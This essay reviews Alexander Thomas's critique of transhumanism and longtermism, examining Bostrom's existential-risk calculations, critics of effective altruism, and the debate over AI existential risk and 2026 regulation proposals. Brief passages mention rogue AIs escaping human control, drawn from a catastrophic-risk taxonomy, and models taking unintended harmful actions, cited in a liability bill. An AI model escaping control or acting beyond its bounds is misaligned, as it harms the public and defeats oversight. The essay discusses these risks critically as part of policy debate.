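# Alexander Thomas on longtermism and the debate over AI existential risk

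## Thomas's case against transhumanism under capitalism

Alexander Thomas is a filmmaker and academic who leads the degree in media production at the University of East London. Thomas's research concerns transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to radically enhance human capacities, perhaps until they become something other than human. Thomas argues that transhumanists think carefully about what technology could do for people but barely consider the economy in which companies build and sell it.

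Thomas first made the argument in a doctoral thesis, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2022), contending that transhumanists underestimate how complicated the relationship between people and technology is. A book with the same main title followed in 2024. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025), an article, traces the spread of transhumanist ideas among technology billionaires and into the US government. Thomas summarizes the case in *Transhumanist Fantasies with Alexander Thomas*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, saying that transhumanists expect AI to bring either radical abundance or total extinction. Thomas also says they reduce life to information processing and intelligence, which amounts to "IQ fetishism".

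Thomas writes as a critical posthumanist. Critical posthumanists reject human supremacy and think that relations with other beings, technology and the environment make people what they are. Thomas sets aside the arguments of the best-known critics of transhumanism, such as Francis Fukuyama, who defend human nature against machines. Rojas-Cortés (2024), reviewing *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* for the *Journal of Posthumanism*, sees this as much of the book's appeal, because complaints about violated human nature have no effect on anyone once a technology works.

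### From transhumanism to longtermism

The biologist Julian Huxley was using the word "transhumanism" by 1951. The modern movement formed around *Extropy*, a journal that Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1989, and an email list started two years later. The members, who called themselves Extropians, leaned strongly libertarian. Nick Bostrom joined the list as a graduate student, and in 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, hoping to make the movement respectable to academics.

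In 2002, as the philosopher Crary (2026) recounts in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". It means a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. On Crary's reading, the potential that Bostrom wanted to protect was the transhumanist one of developing into posthumans. (Crary is not a detached witness: Thomas thanks Crary in the book for a response to the work.)

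Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. It also has roots in Oxford, where longtermism got its name. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in the radical form of the view, the key one. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, Toby Ord and William MacAskill started using the label for the beliefs of a conspicuous subset of effective altruists, many of them affiliated with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

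Critics disagree about how much of this history was planned. In a working paper, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, describes a strategy in which transhumanists presented their aims as humanitarian, embedded them in effective altruism as longtermism, and talked about the safety of new technologies while still advocating their creation. Thomas claims less, calling longtermism an "offshoot" of transhumanism with Bostrom as its main inspiration. The overlap in people and institutions is easy to document, but it doesn't show that every longtermist wants posthumans, since someone can want to prevent extinction and be content with people as they are.

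### Three promises

Thomas uses immanent critique, judging a doctrine by the values its own adherents profess. The values come from *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), where the editors, More and Natasha Vita-More, wrote of "the need for inclusivity, plurality, and continuous questioning of our knowledge". Thomas does not dispute these values, but argues that technology developed under advanced capitalism will defeat all of them. "Advanced capitalism" is Thomas's term for the present economic order, with its concentrated wealth, corporate control of technology and competition in most areas of life.

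This argument doesn't require Thomas to persuade anyone to adopt new values, but it works only against people who already hold the values it appeals to, and More and Vita-More offered theirs as "one aspect" of transhumanism. By Thomas's own account, More thinks that democratic arrangements have no intrinsic value, and Steve Fuller, another transhumanist, would give rights only to those able to assert themselves. Such people may be wrong, but they aren't acting against values they claim to hold.

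Thomas expects the questioning of knowledge to give way to Data Totalitarianism, a drive to turn everything into data that can be used for prediction and control, at the expense of every other kind of understanding. The main example, from Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism", is "data exhaust", the traces people leave when they use websites. Companies discovered that algorithms could predict behaviour from these traces, and advertisers paid for the predictions. Better predictions required more data, so the companies sought to record more of people's lives, and eventually they moved from predicting behaviour to shaping it. The people being observed mostly don't know what the companies have learned, so they are badly placed to question it. In Thomas's view, transhumanists have no defence against this, since they and the companies both welcome big data because it seems to make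 a messy world manageable.

Szczęch (2025) objects in a Polish review, *Alexander Thomas, The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, that corporate power is large but not total. Open-source software and open science provide some counterweight, and the European Union regulates both social media platforms and AI. Part of this objection applies only to Thomas's terminology, because he also expects total control to fail, since surveillance technologies make social life more chaotic and so harder to predict. The point about open science is a stronger objection, because scientists who publish their data for others to check are questioning knowledge within the economic system that Thomas expects to crowd such questioning out.

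Thomas argues that Transcendent Conformity undermines plurality. Transhumanists usually leave it to each person to decide what counts as an enhancement, and they defend a right to "morphological freedom", the freedom to modify one's body or to refuse. Thomas had already called this view of individual agency naive in an earlier chapter, *Transcendent Conformity*, because people make these choices under competition. If everyone else applying for a job has taken something that sharpens attention, few applicants can exercise their right to refuse it without hurting their chances, and the enhancements that spread will be the ones that employers and markets reward. Rojas-Cortés cites the book's present-day example of the US military, whose members might already count as "enhanced" in ways that are not open to everyone. The example supports Thomas's argument because an army decides what counts as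 an improvement for its soldiers.

Szczęch fairly objects that Thomas calls for plurality without specifying whether he means plurality of opinions, values, or ways of living. Szczęch also points out that competition has helped to make lives longer and better, and that Thomas ignores "Euro-Transhumanism", a current that emerged around 2022 and leaves more room for individual freedom. This last point does little to answer Thomas, who thinks that competition has already settled what people will choose.

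Thomas thinks the promise of inclusion will fail worst, through Systemic Dehumanization. Capitalism already concentrates wealth and pushes people out of work, homes and land. Thomas fears that automation could do this on a far larger scale, leaving a few owners of very powerful machines and a mass of people whose labour nobody needs. The idea of enhancement also implies a scale from worse to better, on which ordinary people rank as suboptimal. Thomas cites the example of Elise Bohan, a transhumanist who used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to Thomas, Bohan believes that AI will soon take most jobs and widen inequality, and that the remedy for people with low IQs is better drugs and virtual worlds, with no redistribution of wealth.

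Thomas sees the same ranking of people in longtermism. Bostrom weighs the people alive today against an enormous future population, and Thomas concludes that this makes most living humans expendable so long as the settlement of space stays on course. On his reading, people with the technical expertise to bring that future about would matter much more than the rest. He therefore discusses Bostrom alongside Fuller, who would admit some machines to a "Republic of Humanity" and expel some humans from it, and Julian Savulescu, who has advocated extensive surveillance and compulsory moral enhancement. This grouping is a little unfair to Bostrom, because Fuller proposes the exclusion outright, whereas Thomas infers it from Bostrom's arithmetic about the future. The critique also stops being immanent here, unless longtermists have themselves promised inclusion.

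### The instrumentalism that Thomas finds in both

All these predictions rest on the premise that transhumanism and capitalism share the same instrumentalism, treating people, nature and knowledge chiefly as means to be measured, controlled and used. Thomas reaches this premise through Marxist critical theory. György Lukács argued that people who sell their abilities as commodities come to see themselves and one another as things with functions. Herbert Marcuse extended this argument to technology. He held that in a capitalist society the pursuit of efficiency, which looks like a neutral standard, serves domination and makes any value that slows production look irrational.

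Thomas then points to similarities between transhumanism and capitalism. Transhumanists break people down into genes and neurons, much as data companies break them down into behavioural markers. Transhumanists let individuals decide what is good by choosing their own enhancements, much as defenders of the market leave that decision to consumers, and both assume that these choices will add up to a good society. Both also count growth and efficiency as progress without saying much about what the progress is for.

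The similarities between transhumanism and capitalism are real, but similarity is a weaker claim than dependence, and it matters which one Thomas is making. In the conclusion, Thomas asks whether transhumanism is simply an outgrowth of capitalism and answers carefully that it is "at the very least" a useful narrative for capitalism, because it offers the prospect of epic returns to an economy that depends on speculation. A few pages later, Thomas drops this caution and calls transhumanism capitalism's "narcissistic, egomaniacal outgrowth". Rojas-Cortés takes the stronger claim from the book, that "there is no transhumanism without advanced capitalism".

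Thomas's own history of the movement is the best evidence against the strong version. H.G. Wells was a socialist, as were the biologist J.B.S. Haldane and the scientist J.D. Bernal, who between them set out most of the themes of modern transhumanism in the 1920s. The Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov wanted humanity to conquer death and resurrect its ancestors as a common duty, and condemned the plunder of nature for profit. The socialist line continues today. In 2021, the Marxist journal New Proposals devoted a special issue to the prospects for a Marxist transhumanism. Thomas replies that the early socialists also assumed scientific progress would bring moral progress. He may well be right, but then the mistake is not specific to capitalism. He also finds instrumentalism as far back as Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment, which suggests that it could outlive capitalism.

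James Hughes, a living transhumanist of the left, is a harder case. He founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom in 2004 and has argued for a democratic transhumanism, in which politics would make enhancement broadly inclusive. Thomas treats Hughes with respect and quotes a 2010 essay in which Hughes concedes much of what critics say. Hughes accepts that transhumanists have not faced up to how their technologies erode the free, rational individual who is supposed to choose them, and that supposedly universal morals have a history.

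Thomas's answer to Hughes is mostly about power and draws on Hughes's own account. Hughes reports that by 2009, libertarians supported by organisations that Peter Thiel backed had replaced the progressives in the leadership of Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes also claims that polls of the association's members largely supported the left-wing position. This account is good evidence about who came to run the movement, but it counts against the claim that transhumanist ideas are inherently capitalist, since the members and the funders seem to have wanted different things.

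The theory also creates a difficulty for Thomas, because Hughes's programme looks like an attempt at what Marcuse hoped for. Marcuse believed that people could direct science and technology towards other values. That belief matters to Thomas, who writes in the 2025 article that the future is not a simple choice between technological progress and giving up technology. Thomas could reply that even Hughes expects technology to solve problems that are really social. Thomas also cites Dale Carrico, who coined the word "technoprogressive" and then advised progressives against allying with transhumanists, arguing that a movement marching towards "the future" closes off what democracy ought to keep open. Neither reply shows that publicly funded and democratically controlled enhancement would have to end in exclusion. Thomas therefore has a strong case against Hughes that the left wing of transhumanism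 lost, but a much weaker case that its defeat was inevitable.

### One capitalism or several

Szczęch accepts the immanent critique, agreeing that transhumanists cannot realise their professed values under advanced capitalism and that they wrongly blame human biology for failures that are partly social. But Szczęch disputes how widely the critique applies, arguing that the ruthless competition Thomas describes is mainly American and that a general attack on everything called "capitalism" is misdirected. Szczęch also finds the discussion short of concrete examples and suggests Samsung, whose political influence in South Korea is so great that people describe it as a corporation with its own state. This South Korean example somewhat weakens Szczęch's claim that the ruthless competition is mainly American.

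Still, Thomas's second chapter supports Szczęch's objection more strongly than the Samsung example counts against it. Thomas acknowledges there that national forms of capitalism differ, and describes how, for more than twenty years after 1945, Western governments managed demand, built welfare states and partly shielded workers from the market, while living standards rose. Those countries remained capitalist throughout. If policy could change so much about who gained and who lost, it could presumably also change who gets access to an enhancement, or what a company may do with someone's data. Thomas sees the postwar settlement as temporary and argues that governments took back many of its concessions from the 1980s, which is a fair warning about how long such protections last. Thomas's earlier thesis stated the conclusion more conditionally than the book, saying that "radical social reform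 may be required" before transhumanists could realise their principles. On that wording, the disagreement with Szczęch is about how radical the reform would have to be and whether European regulation is a start.

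## Whose lives count in the longtermist future

In the book's chapter on Systemic Dehumanization, Thomas argues that longtermists let vast numbers of imagined future minds outweigh the people alive now, rank lives by intelligence, favour the rich, and leave economic institutions alone while playing down climate change. Much of this comes from Bostrom's calculations, which Thomas calls "fantastical" and thinks longtermists have accepted as fact.

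### Bostrom's sums

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity would lose by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. Computers built around each star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating one human mind might take 10^17 operations a second. At those rates, 10^38 minds could run at once. If each lived for about a century, a century's delay would forfeit 10^38 lives.

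Bostrom converts this to 10^29 lives a second, which Thomas quotes in both the book and the 2025 article. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the division gives about 3 × 10^28, which Bostrom has rounded up by a factor of three.

Thomas objects that the argument depends on contentious assumptions, such as the possibility of sentient machines. But he leaves out another of Bostrom's estimates, which doesn't depend on machine minds. If every star supported ten billion biological humans, which is also a large assumption, each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

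From such numbers, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. He reasoned that because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades wastes very little of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

The sum that Thomas finds most troubling comes from Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom takes 10^52 future lives as a lower bound and gives that figure a one per cent chance of being correct. He then values a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 lives. The multiplication gives a different answer:

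10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30

Bostrom's figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum found the same mismatch in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether Bostrom meant the old British billion, a million million, but the numbers don't match that way either. A critic quoted in the blog post *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) starts from 10^54 instead, which would widen the gap to a factor of a trillion.

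The error does not weaken Bostrom's conclusion, since the correct figure is larger. But it lends some support to Thomas's claim in the 2025 article that transhumanists use scale to disorient ethical reasoning, because a ten-billion-fold mistake would invalidate any ordinary cost estimate, yet here it does not change what anyone should do. Thomas quotes the sentence without noting the error.

Bostrom also gives a more conservative estimate, which leaves out space settlement and software minds and puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, and this time the arithmetic is correct. The philosopher David Thorstad opens a series of posts with this passage but argues that such estimates are still inflated. His *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*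 identifies background risk as one problem, because preventing extinction this century secures a long future only if nothing else ends humanity soon afterwards.

Suppose, for example, that the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent in every century, the figure that Thomas attributes to Bostrom for the period up to 2100. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises the expectation to five. (With a constant risk r per century, the expected number is (1 − r)/r. Removing the first century's risk makes it 1/r, which is always exactly one more.) This enormous achievement would add one expected century, which is well worth having but would contain far fewer than 10^16 lives.

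Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. Ord calls the present a precipice, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will have survived its most dangerous period. If the risk later falls close to zero, the expected number of future lives is huge again. The calculation therefore depends on a forecast about the distant future, and Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, doubts that the present is so special. Thomas considers all these probabilities hubristic and prefers the astronomer Martin Rees's fifty-fifty estimate, which can be read as an admission of uncertainty. Even read that way, a fifty-fifty chance of catastrophe is hardly a reason to worry less about extinction.

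### Longtermism without total utilitarianism

Bostrom's main argument uses total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Critics have long objected that this view ranks a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller population of people who flourish, because the larger population has more total wellbeing. Thomas's own objection is that Bostrom adopts the standpoint of the universe, from which wars and genocides look like "mere ripples". In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorts dangers by scope and intensity, and lists genocide as a local one.

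But longtermists don't have to be total utilitarians, or utilitarians of any kind. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) argues that the radical view, which it calls strong longtermism, follows from a much wider range of moral positions. The paper defends two separate claims, one about which outcomes are best and one about what people ought to do. Separating them allows for limits on harming people, because it may be wrong for anyone to bring about the best outcome.

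Other philosophers don't rely on the premise that creating happy people is good. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, points out that vast numbers of people will probably exist whatever anyone does now, and that being born later doesn't make someone's wellbeing matter less. Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, considers the view that adding a happy life makes the world no better while adding a miserable one makes it worse, and thinks that one can still argue for the overwhelming importance of the far future on that view. A post for the Global Priorities Project argues by analogy with conservation that if saving resources for future generations matters more the more people it helps, the same should be true of the very long term.

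These arguments answer Thomas's charge that longtermism rests on one peculiar moral theory, but they give less support to the priority Bostrom gives to survival. If creating happy people has no value, it is no loss that extinction would prevent future people from being born, and the reason to care about the far future is to improve the lives in it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, therefore consider the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism weak for now. They say that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but that this doesn't make the far future the overriding concern.

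Crary accepts that not all longtermists contemplate violence for the sake of the future, but finds "frighteningly few safeguards" in their theories. Some longtermists share the worry. Thomas quotes Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom's calculations remind him of the saying about breaking eggs to make an omelette, which people have used to excuse genocide.

The difficulty with huge numbers also appears in a founding text of the movement, Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead shows that the simplest assumptions behind the case for the far future lead to what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. Beckstead admits he has no solution and recommends that people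 keep using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully". This advice relies heavily on personal judgment, which supports Thomas's suspicion that multiplication can't settle the matter.

The reply that concedes most to Thomas appeals only to people alive today. Bostrom considered it in 2003. Sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people then living, a loss he placed in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 60 million of those people in expectation, but cutting it by a billionth of a billionth of a point would save less than a billionth of one person. Concern for present people therefore justifies serious work against extinction, but not the trade-offs that alarm Thomas. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* adds that a civilisation has to survive to solve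 its other problems.

But Bostrom argued that if people alive today have even a one per cent chance of living long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, their possible gains are also astronomical. Someone who cares only about people alive today then has a reason to speed up technology before they die, and must weigh that against safety.

### What "intelligent life" includes

Thomas also objects to what Bostrom wants to save. Bostrom defines existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just humanity. Thomas infers that Bostrom's highest good is intelligence of a narrow, instrumental kind. Those with less of it would count for less, and the standard would keep rising as posthumans became more intelligent.

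The definition of existential risk doesn't rank living people. It describes a kind of event, the end or permanent crippling of a whole lineage, and assigns no value to individuals. Nothing in it raises the standard. Total utilitarianism doesn't rank living people either, since it counts a given amount of wellbeing equally whoever enjoys it. It can count posthumans with a greater capacity for wellbeing for more than people, but those posthumans don't exist yet.

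Bostrom does rank futures, though. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", his term for getting close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as people wiped out by nuclear war. Bostrom has also written that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology may be an existential catastrophe. Thomas cites Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who accuse Bostrom of conflating the duty to prevent extinction with a duty to become posthuman. The accusation seems right here, since many people would accept the first duty and reject the second.

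A ranking of futures implies a ranking of living people only if some people do more than others to bring about the better future. Thomas supplies this assumption for Bostrom when arguing that only people with technological expertise would matter much. Beckstead came closer than Bostrom to stating it outright.

### Rich lives and poor lives

Beckstead distinguishes the direct benefits of a good act from its "ripple effects". Curing a child's blindness improves the child's life, frees the parents' time and makes the child a more productive worker later. These benefits spread to other people, and if they spread for long enough, they could matter more than the cure. He suggests that saving lives in poor countries may have significantly smaller ripple effects, because rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers. The same reasoning led him to give less priority to the suffering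 of animals on factory farms.

Thomas quotes Beckstead as flatly concluding that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Thomas's ellipsis omits Beckstead's statement that the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, and also the words "it now seems more plausible to me", which made the conclusion tentative.

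The missing words soften the claim without changing its direction, but the rest of the thesis qualifies it more seriously. Beckstead uses "important" to mean only good or bad in its consequences for the world, and he explicitly sets aside questions of justice and special obligation. He does not claim great confidence in his main thesis. He also writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach into the future or how beneficial they are, though the comparison between rich and poor countries depends on both.

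Besides, "other things being equal" leaves out cost, and saving a life is usually far cheaper in a poor country. If saving a life in a rich country did ten times as much for the future but cost a hundred times as much, the same donation would still do ten times as much good in the poor country.

Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary reports the note but fairly objects that Beckstead hasn't disavowed the reasoning. That reasoning still makes the importance of saving people depend on how productive their country happens to be, and Thomas is right to find this disturbing in a world that colonialism did much to shape.

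Thomas goes further, claiming that people have used longtermism to justify transferring wealth from the poor to the rich. One paragraph of a thesis is weak evidence for this, especially as Ord founded Giving What We Can to fight extreme poverty. Crary's figures on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, are stronger evidence. Its charitable Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, and roughly $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar items at organisations linked to MacAskill. But these figures show a rich donor neglecting the poor by funding institutions close to its own advisers, rather than taking money from the poor.

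### Institutions and the climate

Thomas takes the complaint about institutions largely from Crary's 2023 essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Crary argues that longtermists inherit "an uncritical attitude toward existing political and economic institutions" from effective altruism, and traces it to their method of measuring wellbeing from a detached standpoint so that they can compare outcomes across countries, species and centuries. Crary thinks people can't recognise an injustice that way, because they have to know the history of the arrangements that keep producing it. Longtermists who leave that history out will favour measures that fit existing arrangements and overlook the movements trying to change them.

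Thomas adds that Bostrom treats altruism as a scarce resource, which donors shouldn't "fritter" away on inefficient projects. Thomas sees this as capitalist optimisation applied to morality. But anyone with a limited amount to give has to choose between projects, whether they live under capitalism or socialism.

Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have responded to the institutional criticism by arguing that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from assessing social movements or using qualitative evidence. Crary answers that effective altruism's method rules this out. That seems too strong, since someone can study the history of an injustice and then ask how much good it would do to end it. Crary is more convincing about what tends to happen in practice, because donors who became rich under the present arrangements have little reason to fund a challenge to them.

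Thomas says that Ord and MacAskill expect climate change "just" to kill billions, and that they consider this "a comparatively trifling issue". Their own words don't support this. Ord writes that 13 degrees of warming would be "a global calamity of an unprecedented scale", though not an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees. Both are judging what it would take to end humanity, and a disaster that some people survive can still be grave. MacAskill also calls the damage that warming could do to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice".

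Crary is more accurate about the proposed remedies. Those in the two books are mostly clean energy, geoengineering and international schemes to cut emissions, all of which governments could pursue within the present economy. MacAskill does write that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because MacAskill's practical advice is to donate to effective non-profits.

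Crary also makes an argument that longtermists should take seriously on their own terms. Ord and MacAskill rank AI and engineered pathogens above climate change because they think these are more likely to cause extinction. But Ord accepts that environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly, by destabilising politics and making other dangers worse. It isn't obvious why an indirect risk should matter less. Longtermists could answer that climate change adds less to the total risk than AI does, but they would first need to count those indirect effects. A ranking by extinction risk also leaves out the people warming is already killing or driving from their homes. Moderate longtermists can treat that suffering as a separate reason to act, but radical ones have to let the far future outweigh it.

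### Putting the future to a vote

In the 2026 talk, Crary recommended keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting the humanities and social sciences in universities. Cremer and Kemp would start with the study of existential risk. They think the field does important work but relies too heavily on what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

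Cremer and Kemp mainly object that few people hold these views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent from men. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry about its influence, since scholars of existential risk already have the attention of the United Nations and the British government, and bad advice could itself cause a catastrophe.

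They propose that researchers separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the questions of whether extinction would be bad and what sort of future would be best. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research. They think a wider public should deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

This would meet much of Thomas's demand for plural futures without waiting for the end of advanced capitalism. Its weakness is that future people can't take part and living voters may care little about them, a neglect that longtermists set out to correct. But nobody elected a small group of researchers backed by wealthy donors to speak for future people either.

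## Whose interests the AI existential-risk debate serves

In the book, Thomas calls AI safety concerns "not without justification" and discusses *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), in which the safety researchers Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside divide the dangers into malicious use, an AI arms race, accidents in the organisations that build AI, and rogue AIs that escape human control. Thomas finds the malicious uses credible, including bioterrorism and entrenched authoritarian rule, and treats rogue AI as an extension of organisational accidents. But Thomas complains that sorting the dangers this way draws attention to the technology and away from the economy in which companies develop it.

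That is only partly fair to Hendrycks and colleagues. They give competition a category of its own, and Thomas quotes them on companies putting profits before safety. In one of the proposals from safety researchers closest to Thomas's politics, they also suggest that governments may eventually need direct public control of general-purpose AI, because private developers may never properly account for the risks they impose on everyone else.

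### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Thomas argues that talk of catastrophe is "very helpful for AI companies" because it encourages governments to put resources into AGI (AI that matches humans across most cognitive work) and makes products already on sale look acceptable so long as they don't kill everyone. Meanwhile, people overlook the harm that AI already does. Thomas's examples include biased decisions about marginalised groups, pay of less than two dollars an hour for workers who labelled descriptions of torture and child abuse, and companies' use of artists' work without permission to train systems that compete with those artists. Thomas also cites a forecast that information and communications technology will produce 14 per cent of global emissions by 2040, though that industry includes far more than AI.

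A warning can be useful to a company and still be true, and Thomas doesn't claim otherwise. Some of the people he names as adding to the alarm had no product to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI research down, which would have badly hurt AI companies.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether fear of extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the speed of development then frightened people. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of AI doomsday, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Individuals can care about both, but a parliament has limited time to spend on AI.

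Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. The second experiment introduced ratings of how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and the third used all three measures.

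The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the third, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

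In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The third experiment found no such drop, but it had no British participants. "Do not distract" in the paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

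The experiments also can't settle Thomas's claim about governments. Participants rated the risks minutes after reading a few headlines and could give both kinds a high rating without having to choose between them. Lawmakers have to choose which bill to debate, and funders which project to pay for, often after years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulatory attention.

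Some evidence suggests that extinction is a poor subject for distracting the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems.

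### When the companies ask for regulation

The events of late 2026 test Thomas's claim about corporate interests more directly. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea the same day. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the wait would be 60 to 90 days and that Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or releases.

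Much of this fits Thomas's account. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so the danger becomes a reason for Anthropic to carry on. The waiting period restricts using a model to build its successor, but not selling it to customers. Anthropic had also launched on the stock market on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), eleven days before the essay came out.

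In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argued against the September version. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of others. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because those on lower pay would eventually apply for jobs there. Banks accept embedded supervisors only because governments require them. This is a strong objection to a voluntary scheme, but Amodei's November proposal would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

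David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, also accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. His argument resembles Thomas's, but Sacks calls the fears "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* and wants to leave safety to the developers, whereas Thomas wants regulation that also covers labour, data and the environment. The same suspicion about motives can therefore support opposite policies, so one has to look at what a rule would do. Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, so Sacks's objection depends largely on whether Congress would extend it to small models.

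If fear of catastrophe gives companies as much power over governments as Thomas suggests, it has worked slowly. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new laws had been passed. The companies did get a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, under which they police themselves, as Thomas would have predicted. But Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, a real disadvantage for a company in a race.

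The news outlet Transformer compared the three major proposals now before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Neither appears to serve the companies' interests. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require less of them, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Still, Thomas's complaint that "safety" is too narrow applies to these bills, because their main powers concern dangerous models, and blocking a model's release does nothing for the people who labelled its training data.

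### Shared risk and private gain

Thomas's claim about fairness holds whatever the companies' motives are. Everyone bears the risk of an AI catastrophe without being asked, while the profits go to a few. Thomas says that most people stand to gain only "deeper systemic inequality". That is an exaggeration, because people who own no shares in a company can still benefit from a medicine that its AI helps to discover. But the point about consent doesn't depend on that exaggeration, since the hope of a medicine doesn't entitle a company to risk other people's lives without their consent.

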